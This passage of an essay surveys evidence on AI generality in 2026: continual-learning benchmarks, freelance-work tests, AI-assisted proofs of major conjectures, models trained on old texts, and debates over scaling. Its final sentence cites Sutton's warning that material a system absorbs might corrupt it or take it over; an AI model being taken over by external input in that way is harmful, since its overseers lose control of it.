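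*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to office work. It has 120 series of five assignments, each set in one professional role, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the series. These figures look low partly because a failure locks the agent out of every later assignment in the series. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of them all and finish 24% of the series. The results are therefore close to those of a competent agent that neither improves nor declines. However, later assignments may be harder, in which case a steady pass rate could hide some learning.

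### Learning from tutorial videos

People also learn at work by watching someone explain a task. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang, 2026) tested whether a model with fixed weights could learn chess openings this way. The system watches videos and writes a kind of textbook from them. It writes questions about each video, keeps those the model can't yet answer, and rewrites the relevant chapters. It accepts a revision only if the model then answers more questions correctly. During the test, the model reads the table of contents and opens up to three chapters.

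The test had 110 multiple-choice questions from videos the system hadn't used.

| Videos watched | GPT-5.2 with the textbook | GPT-5.2 searching transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| 12 | 48.2% | 42.7% |
| 24 | 57.3% | 38.2% |
| 36 | 61.8% | 43.6% |
| 48 | 64.5% | 37.3% |

The textbook drew on pictures from the videos as well as the words, while the search had only the words. To see how much the pictures mattered, Zhao and colleagues ran a separate comparison with Gemini 3.5 Flash and all 48 videos. Searching transcripts scored 60.0%, a textbook written from transcripts alone scored 62.1%, and the full textbook scored 71.8%. In this comparison, most of the gain came from the pictures, and organizing the words added little by itself. The full textbook was less than a fifth as long as the transcripts, and a version built with Gemini 3 Flash cost about 38 cents a video.

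Most of these questions test knowledge of openings, but Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 play against itself with only one side given the textbook. A strong chess program rated that side's position as better after three moves in 69% of games, and after five moves in 62.5%. So GPT-5.2 could use some of what it had read, at least for the first few moves.

The human comparison is very small. The participants came from the research team itself, and Zhao and colleagues didn't report how many of the three took part. They scored higher than the system, and most of their improvement came from a few videos, often a single good one. This fits the common view that people need fewer examples but can't establish it, because one to three researchers who had designed the test are a poor guide to how quickly people in general learn chess from videos.

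### Evidence from paid work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released it in October 2025. In *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, Jones (2025) reported that a panel of 40 judges thought a reasonable client would accept only 2.5% of the best agent's work. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

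This increase came from new models and better tools, so most of the learning took place in the developers' training runs. It doesn't show that agents learn on the job, because the projects are separate and no client comes back with a second one. Each brief is new, which calls for some adaptability, but quick adaptation in games can't explain the differences between models. GPT-6 Astra had solved the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people but scored half as much as Fable on freelance work. Knowledge of professional software, careful checking and taste probably matter more. HRD America's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* notes that models trained on huge collections of images can sway judges with polished visual work, an advantage that doesn't extend to projects with detailed specifications.

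Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available points. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but even a report that earns 82% may need a person to redo its most important part.

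Many of the faults Hong found look like poor judgment. Besides reusing existing ideas, models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. More background knowledge might not fix these habits, though feedback might. Epoch's employees have done these tasks repeatedly and been corrected by colleagues, so the standard for the models includes what those employees learned on the job. A fairer test of learning would give a model the grader's comments on each report and check whether the next one was better, over several months.

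### Is learning on the job the main barrier?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that models can't do most office work mainly because they lack continual learning. He thought people are valuable to employers largely because they absorb how a workplace operates and keep getting better at their tasks. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

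The reply is that long context and notes are enough, because a language model already has most of the skills it needs, does most of its work in text, and can read a long manual in seconds. On this view, the model is more like an experienced musician who needs to know which pieces the band plays. The students' games support this, since a model with fixed weights and a record of earlier rounds improved as much as the average person.

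Epoch AI's board game comes close to testing the saxophone argument directly, because Epoch also gave models a strategy guide containing everything one experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives out of 21. That improvement is modest for such a thorough guide, and it seems to favor Patel. But Epoch later wrote a guide with more specific, step-by-step instructions, and scores rose by more. Written advice can evidently transfer a good deal of skill when it is detailed enough, but the July models couldn't work out such advice from their own games.

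Patel's claim is weakest for short, self-contained jobs. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months without any learning from one project to the next, so something other than the lack of such learning had been holding agents back on a large share of those projects. The claim is more plausible for jobs that depend on months of accumulated experience, such as managing a client or maintaining an old computer system. The experiments provide little evidence about these jobs, since most cover between five and a few dozen tasks, which a person could do in a few days.

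## Producing new ideas as a test of generality

Invention is a demanding test of adaptability because nobody can teach a scientist a theory that doesn't exist yet. In the spring of 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that machines able to "produce paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". By late November, however, AI systems had proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

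The Foundation thought reasoning models could automate any field if the model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Its example was a new result in quantum physics that the physicist Steve Hsu published in late 2025. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. Its literature is largely public, and mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Proofs are therefore good evidence about whether AI can have new ideas at all, but weaker evidence about whether it can have them in fields without an exact way to check answers.

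### The Unique Games Conjecture

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an internal model. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002.

Suppose the tables at a wedding stand in a circle, and each seating rule links two guests, such as "Ben sits three tables clockwise from Ana". If some seating obeys every rule, the planner can find it easily by putting Ana at one table, working out everyone else's place from the rules, and moving Ana to the next table if that fails. But if even the best seating breaks 1% of the rules, one bad rule early in the chain can misplace everyone after it. According to the conjecture, when there are enough tables, finding a seating that obeys even 1% of the rules in such cases is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that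 nobody knows how to solve quickly.

People seem to have contributed little to most of the October results beyond choosing the problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that outsiders can't check how much the prompts helped, because OpenAI published them for only ten results.

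The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, did see a new idea in this one. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first reactions. Proofs in this area usually use a code, which turns each possible answer into a long, redundant string so that a few spot checks will expose most false answers. Earlier researchers had relied on a few standard codes, but Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She also found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help, and still suspected that a more natural proof exists.

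Human experts were getting close by a similar route. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumors of OpenAI's proof on September 11. By then, he and two doctoral students had proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 version, after he had spent seven years on related questions. They hurried to release a 95-page paper three days later. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026) reports that their proof also depends on a new code. If the rumors were accurate, OpenAI's model had its proof before that paper appeared, so it presumably didn't copy the idea from them.

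### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The conjecture concerns a polynomial of degree *d* that takes a string of bits and returns a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the result changes when that bit flips. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, states that if the result varies by a fixed amount across random inputs, then at least one bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of *d*, regardless of the number of bits.

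This limits quantum computers because the probability that a quantum program answers "yes" is a polynomial whose degree is at most twice the number of times the program reads its input. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit and substitute its value into the polynomial, which removes some of the uncertainty. It can then repeat this with the next most influential bit. After a number of readings that grows only as a power of the degree, the remaining bits hardly matter on most inputs. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

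PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits the proof to a research system that the company built around a non-public Anthropic model. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the system proposed approaches and checked intermediate steps, found a proof on the third day, and then improved it twice. PSI chose the problem, but Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made a perhaps more inventive contribution in 2009 by turning a vague question about quantum speedups into a precise one about polynomials. The proof confirmed what most researchers expected, and Lean has checked it. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case are studying the proof and preparing a shorter account, which should make the proof's originality easier to judge.

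### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the three results involved the most human guidance. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the number of primes stays very close to a known estimate. If this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the estimate is off by at most roughly 100 million for primes up to 10^16, of which there are about 280 trillion. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof made with the company's model Claude.

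MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of the discovery. The search began in a simpler setting, and Alpöge then steered it toward another in which two ideas had a chance of combining. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and two organizations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Mathematicians know it is correct but can't yet say what the new idea in it is. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

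A weaker result from OpenAI's October release is better understood. It proves the first limit of its type on the same error, though the limit sounds weak at roughly 100 trillion for primes up to 10^16. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have made sense of this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and one commentator rated its originality as "nothing much". But the number theorist Frank Calegari thought no one had imagined proving so much without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

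### Combining old ideas

If the quasi-Riemann proof joins two known methods, a skeptic can say that AI recombines human ideas and has none of its own. A comment by the mathematician Roman Sauer in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) makes it harder to separate recombining ideas from having new ones. Sauer's favorite trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found it, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick was his, but he called the solutions "deeply creative" because the hard part was seeing that it applied to those problems.

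People also invent mostly by combining known ideas. Einstein took the geometry of general relativity from nineteenth-century mathematicians, and nobody considers the theory unoriginal for that reason. If we dismissed every combination of known ideas, we would dismiss most human discoveries. AI has produced new ideas by any standard that people could also meet.

However, few of these ideas changed the questions mathematicians were asking. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which astonished Go experts when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. The comparison is apt, but it also shows a limit, because people had invented the game and posed the hypothesis.

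### Counting solved problems

Striking cases could be lucky exceptions, so a count is useful. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. AI produced some of the recent solutions alone, and people found others with heavy AI assistance.

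Brute search for counterexamples can't explain most of AI's progress, though some suspected that AI mostly finds them. One graph that violates a statement about all graphs is enough to disprove it, and a fast machine can check a great many graphs. A proof is harder to reach this way because it has to cover infinitely many cases, which can't all be checked one by one. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among 372 results, or 21%.

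A count of solved problems can still overstate how much is new. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 through August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but in some cases the change only recorded the rediscovery of a solution found years before. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it does not produce a new idea. Problems also differ in importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the results up to July as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics, and sorts its own collection of open problems into tiers of significance to make later results easier to interpret.

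### What a proof leaves out

A finished proof shows little about how efficiently its author learned or worked. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of an average result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result rises to about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of those it tried. The quasi-Riemann result came from a different procedure, so the three-hour average doesn't apply to it.

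These figures also leave out the model's training, which presumably covered much of the mathematical literature and a vast number of problems with checkable answers. In Chollet's terms, all this counts as priors, and nobody outside the company can estimate how much they contributed to each solution. The proofs show that the model can go beyond what anyone has published, but not that it can do so with as little experience as a mathematician needs.

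Posing a conjecture well also takes a good deal of human judgment. Someone has to decide which objects matter and state exactly what would count as an answer. Simon's programmer had to give GPS that same statement, as the first of five things it needed. Unlike GPS, these systems devise many of the intermediate steps themselves, including an entirely new code. To show that it could also choose the question, an AI would need to propose a conjecture or definition that mathematicians then find worth years of work.

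### Research without an exact check

Research outside mathematics rarely has a precise question or a reliable way to check the answer, and AI has done less well there. In Epoch AI's November tests, models working on research tasks reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

These findings are consistent with the proofs. A failed step in a proof eventually shows up as a gap or a contradiction, which Lean rejects automatically, so the model has to revise a bad first attempt. A mediocre research plan still reads well, and nothing forces the model to look for a better one. Epoch's models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to judge their own plans would not have solved the problem.

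The comparison is imperfect, though, because Epoch tested public models while OpenAI and PSI used unreleased ones, and a few research tasks at one organization are a small sample. A better experiment would give the same model each research task with and without expert criticism after every draft. If criticism led it to original plans, lack of feedback would be the main problem. If it still produced polished versions of familiar plans, ARC Prize's view of invention would look stronger.

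### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that comes closer to measuring paradigm-shifting innovation. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen because important pieces of general relativity existed by 1911, but nobody had put them together. Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by about 0.83 arcseconds. General relativity gives about 1.7, because space is curved as well as time. A model that merely extended the ideas of 1911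 would therefore probably predict half the correct bending, which an examiner could easily detect.

Passing this test would refute the claim that machines can't produce a paradigm shift, provided that the training data contained no later physics and the examiner didn't reveal too much. Asking for "a theory in which gravity curves spacetime" would reveal most of the discovery. Even asking about Mercury's orbit would tell the model which of many anomalies was important. The model would also have to choose its own best theory, because if it produced a million and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have done part of the work.

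Failure would prove much less, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, and Einstein needed four more years. The test fits Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires a machine to match what the most gifted people have done, but a machine could fail it and still learn as readily as an ordinary person.

### Models trained on old texts

*Introducing talkie* (2026), by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, describes an early model of this kind, with 13 billion weights, that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. When its prompt included a few example programs, talkie could sometimes write correct Python, a language that first appeared in 1991, but only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. The reasoning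 is modest, but talkie can't have copied it from other Python programs.

In *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), Michael Hla tested a smaller model, trained on text from before 1900, directly on physics. When given the results of landmark experiments, the model sometimes produced fragments of the right ideas, such as that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but it couldn't reason well enough to build a theory from them. Such fragments are weak evidence of invention, because a reader who knows the answer will notice a lucky sentence and overlook the wrong ones.

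Leakage of later text into the training data is the main threat to these experiments. A library may record a 1960 reprint under its original date of 1890, or an old book may carry a modern introduction. Developers can filter documents by date and search them for words that didn't exist before the cutoff, but some later text still gets through. Facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal got into an earlier version of talkie, and some facts about the Second World War still got into the larger one. Developers can also question a model about later events, or measure the probability it assigns to descriptions of events from each year, which should fall after the cutoff date. Later training creates another risk if a modern model writes or grades the practice answers, because the training may then reward ideas that only a modern reader would recognize as right.

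None of these checks can prove that a model has seen no later text, and for the 1911 test a few stray pages on relativity could spoil the result. Stricter filtering worsens the other main problem, the shortage of text. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are about a fortieth of the 10 trillion in a typical large collection, and even fewer survive from before 1911. If a model trained on the pre-1911 text can't derive general relativity, it may lack inventiveness, or it may be too weak to do advanced physics. Developers could separate these explanations by first testing whether the model can solve difficult problems from textbooks of the period, and asking it for a new theory only if it can.

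### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. After GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the games in ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize pointed out that their rules and goals are fixed. It was exploring how later tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build better AI systems.

Open-ended innovation is hard to score. An exact score needs a target, and setting a target in advance makes the task closed-ended. Human judges could rate originality instead, but they might reward ideas that are merely strange. Test designers could also score an idea by its effects, without having to know in advance what a good idea looks like. For example, a player might invent a tool or a notation in an artificial world and then face new tasks there, and the score would depend on how much the invention helped.

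A model that passed a test of this kind would have invented something useful in a world with no literature to borrow from. Neither the proofs nor the 1911 test can guarantee that. Passing would not show that the model could change a science, where testing an idea may take decades. If ordinary people could pass, a model's failure would be more informative than a failure on the 1911 test, because the model would lack something that most people have. But a failure in the first few months would be weak evidence, because models caught up quickly on ARC-AGI-3.

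## Whether scaling current methods is enough

Scaling means giving a system more data, more weights and more computing power without changing its basic design. People who disagree about whether that is enough often have different goals. A company may want a system that does most kinds of work well, however much training it takes. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence wants a system that learns an unfamiliar task as quickly as a person does. The BabyLM researchers want one that becomes competent from the 100 million words a 13-year-old has encountered.

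Scaling has made models much more widely competent, and in 2026 the largest models also learned small games in fewer moves than people. It has done much less for the BabyLM goal of learning from about as much data as a child gets, because the rules forbid adding data. More computing power can partly replace data, but in Kim and colleagues' pretraining experiments it cut the data needed by less than a factor of ten, while a large model uses closer to 100,000 times as much data as a child. It is therefore consistent to believe that scaling will produce machines able to do most jobs but never one that learns from as little data as a child does.

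### What counts as a current method

In 2020, scaling a language model meant pretraining a larger network on more text. This barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's set of puzzles. In a comment that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet pointed out that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a much larger model from 2025, reached only about 10%, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. By then the reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%.

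It was therefore right to predict in 2020 that language models would solve these puzzles, but wrong to predict that larger pretraining runs would be enough. Developers have since added tools, saved notes and retained reasoning. Scaling has already failed if these additions count as new ideas, but if each counts as scaling once it has worked, nothing could ever show that scaling is not enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025 that the distinction between scaling and new ideas becomes ambiguous once people find better ways to use their computing power.

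As of December 2026, the current methods are pretraining, reinforcement learning, reasoning before answering, and a harness that gives the model tools and memory. The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to do what people intend). As far as outsiders can tell, Astra is a product of these current methods.

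### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, used the history of AI to argue for relying on computing power. He reviewed 70 years of research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built what they knew about the subject into their programs, which improved for a while. Then a more general method that could use far more computation overtook them. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs with hand-written knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did more calculation.

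Sutton argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially but hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve. Over a longer period, methods that can use all the extra computation do best, and Sutton names search and learning as the two that use it most effectively.

The same pattern appeared on ARC-AGI-3 within five months. In April, the harness that ARC Prize had filled with human knowledge of the games did far better than any model alone. By September, Astra had outperformed that harness on harder games, using memory features that contained no such knowledge.

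Sutton's essay is weaker support for scaling language models than many people think. It favors methods that improve with computation, but it doesn't identify language models as the best of these, and Sutton thinks they are not. People also had to invent the general methods before scale could show how good they were. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips. If someone finds a better learning method, Sutton's argument will be a reason to scale that one instead.

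### Learning to learn from varied training

The scaling hypothesis holds that simple networks with simple learning rules will become generally intelligent if they train on enough varied experience. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), in response to GPT-3, which was 117 times as large as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

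Gwern's explanation is that networks learn whatever is easiest. A network that sees only a few sums can store the answers. But there are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000 and a trillion ways to add two numbers below a million, and GPT-3 had only 175 billion weights. Storing answers soon takes more room than the network has, while a procedure for adding digits and carrying stays the same size. With enough sums in the training text, the procedure becomes the easiest way to predict them.

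Limited capacity may also lead a network to learn how to learn. Web text is full of short runs of similar items, such as vocabulary lists and quizzes, each with its own pattern. A network that can't store all the patterns will predict better if it learns to work out a pattern from the first few items. Gwern cites a similar effect in video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels but got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to succeed on levels they had never seen.

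If this is right, a model trained on enough variety should learn tasks quickly even when they are unlike any it has practiced. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence for this so far, because its weights didn't change during the games, so its ability to learn them must have come from earlier training. But it is unclear how unfamiliar the games were. A developer could train a model on thousands of small puzzle games and get the same score from a narrower ability. Claude Opus 5 improved a lot on ARC-AGI-3 but much less on Ning's private puzzles, which is roughly what such training would produce.

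Advocates of scaling also point to its record. Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in 2022 that "the curves have not bent", and since then language models have mastered three generations of ARC tests that Chollet and his colleagues built to expose their limits. It is reasonable to expect models to master the next such test too. But the record is weaker evidence that current methods lack nothing essential. A test has to be easy to score, which also makes it easier to train for. Models also passed ARC-AGI-1 only after developers added reasoning, and much of the final score on ARC-AGI-3 came from another addition, retained memory.

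### Chollet on knowledge and checkable answers

Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that reasoning models could reliably automate a type of task without new science if pretraining covered the necessary knowledge and there was a way to check the answers. They expected models to struggle with other tasks. They thought AGI would require new ideas, including a way to separate reasoning from knowledge, and they placed machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

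The best models mastered ARC-AGI-3 within six months, although it was supposed to be beyond them. ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that people would keep their lead in action efficiency. The premise behind that prediction may still hold, because wins can be checked exactly and developers can build as many practice games as they can afford.

Other tests of Astra support Chollet's picture of uneven ability. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on a broad index of intelligence, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same minimal harness. A large improvement in general learning ability should probably have raised its score on the broad index too. However, quick learning may matter little on that index, which Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks,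 mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) describes as a test of knowledge, programming and reading comprehension. The article also reports that Epoch AI's combination of more than 50 benchmarks put Astra clearly first.

Chollet's critics can accept his premise that models depend on knowledge and still disagree about how much this matters. Developers can pay to extend a model's knowledge and to build checks for one field after another. Chollet and colleagues expected steady progress over the following 12 to 24 months as people looked for problems that were both important and affordable. If this work eventually covers most jobs, models' dependence on knowledge won't stop them from being widely competent, but it will matter most in jobs nobody prepared them for.

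In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set progress toward AGI back by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated the remark in October 2026 as a criticism of the industry's focus on language models. A month earlier, Chollet had brought his own AGI forecast forward because of an OpenAI model. That change fits poorly with his remark, though nobody can know what other lines of research would have achieved with the same money.

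### Sutskever on generalization

Sutskever is puzzled by the contrast between models' test scores and their everyday mistakes. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

Sutskever explains this by comparing two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests others will use to judge their models.

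Some of the human advantage might come from evolution, especially in seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, which didn't exist for most of human evolution. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning. Part of this may be a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewards only finished attempts lacks such a signal. Sutskever grants that a value function would only speed up training, so he doesn't regard its absence as the fundamental problem.

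Sutskever predicted that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. Nobody outside the AI companies can test this directly, because the companies rarely publish how much computation a model used. The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of his prediction. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, and models proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But Epoch AI found in November that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people, faults one might expect in Sutskever's first student.

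The best reply to Sutskever is that a company can simply pay for 10,000 hours of practice, which would take up much of a student's youth. If developers can supply that much practice in every important field, a model that learns poorly can still do the work well. Sutskever also mentions a possible obstacle to his own approach, which is that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. In that case, a machine that learned as well as a person might need a great deal of computing power.

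### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton, one of the best-known critics of language models, told Patel in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025 that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, but not what will happen as a result of their own actions. In an ordinary conversation, a model gets no signal of whether its reply was right, and an unexpected response doesn't change its weights. Sutton therefore thinks language modeling has no goal and gives the model no truth to check its replies against. He expects systems that learn from their own actions to overtake language models, because they can gain experience without limit, whereas the supply of human text is limited.

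Patel objected that models trained to solve Olympiad problems do have a goal, which is to get the answer right. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a reasoner can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the world.

ARC-AGI-3 tests that reply fairly directly, because a player can find out what a key does only by pressing it. Astra learned what the keys did, and in one setup it wrote programs that compared its predictions with what happened next. So a system that began by imitating text can learn the consequences of its own actions, at least within a game. Sutton's account made this seem unlikely. However, the system still doesn't retain what it learns in its weights.

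That limit is central to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with Sutton and his former student Javed, who together founded the company Oak Lab. Javed accepts that new text in the prompt can change what a model does, but thinks some learning has to change the model's weights. He gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

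Sutton and Javed also doubt that developers can prepare a model for everything in advance. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation, partly because it contains many other agents. A learner can only approximate the world, so it has to keep adjusting to the part it is in. They don't think synthetic training data can remove this need, because somebody has to know what good data looks like. To train a drone to navigate by echoes in simulation, experts would first have to understand the problem well enough to simulate it, whereas the drone could learn by flying.

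The interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that several companies had trained self-driving systems mainly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed answered that engineers had to keep finding and correcting errors in the simulators. This is a good answer only as long as finding and correcting those errors requires human engineers. Qiushi Engine, which led the smaller BabyLM track in September, already designs and tests training methods for small language models on its own.

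Patel gave a fuller reply to Sutton in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long, so he saw no sharp boundary between the two. He also compared human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but did not lead civilization to a dead end. Patel expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton wants. If he is right, current methods would be enough to reach AGI, though better ones would soon replace them.

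### World models and symbols

Yann LeCun argues that a machine needs a world model, an internal way to predict the results of its actions, and that predicting text is a poor way to acquire one. One of his examples is that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever doubts that this shows fast learning from scratch. He recalls that at five, having seen little beyond his parents' house, he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, so evolution may have supplied much of the necessary vision.

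LeCun also made a more precise argument in talks from 2023. Suppose each token has a small probability *e* of taking an answer irreversibly off course. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens will be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens will be right about once in 22,000 attempts. By this reasoning, the longest AI proofs of 2026 should have been almost impossible. But the formula wrongly assumes that a model can never repair an error. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, and the proof checker Lean rejects faulty steps. LeCun's worry is still reasonable for long tasks where nothing exposes a mistake.

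Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs world models made of explicit symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus took Astra's algebra-like notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games as vindication. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and predicted many problems on open-ended tasks and the best performance on tasks whose answers can be checked. Epoch AI's November results fit that prediction reasonably well.

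But Astra's notes also support the case for scaling. Marcus was right that symbols are useful for this kind of problem, but advocates of scaling can reply that a network will learn to use symbols if they help. There is no public evidence that engineers gave Astra this notation. However, as Marcus complains, outsiders know little about how the system works, so they can't rule out that OpenAI trained it specifically to write such notes.

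### One training run, many copies

Human-like efficiency may also matter less for machines than for people. Sutton himself points out that each child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas developers could train one AI and copy it, which he calls "a huge savings". Suppose a model needs 100,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a trade. If a million copies then work in that trade, each copy's share of the training is a tenth of what one person needs.

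Copies might also share what they learn afterward. Patel suggested to Sutskever that copies of one model could work in every kind of job and combine their lessons, so that the model could eventually do them all. People can't merge their minds this way. Sutton thinks copies could share knowledge but warns that material a system takes in from elsewhere might corrupt it or even take it over.

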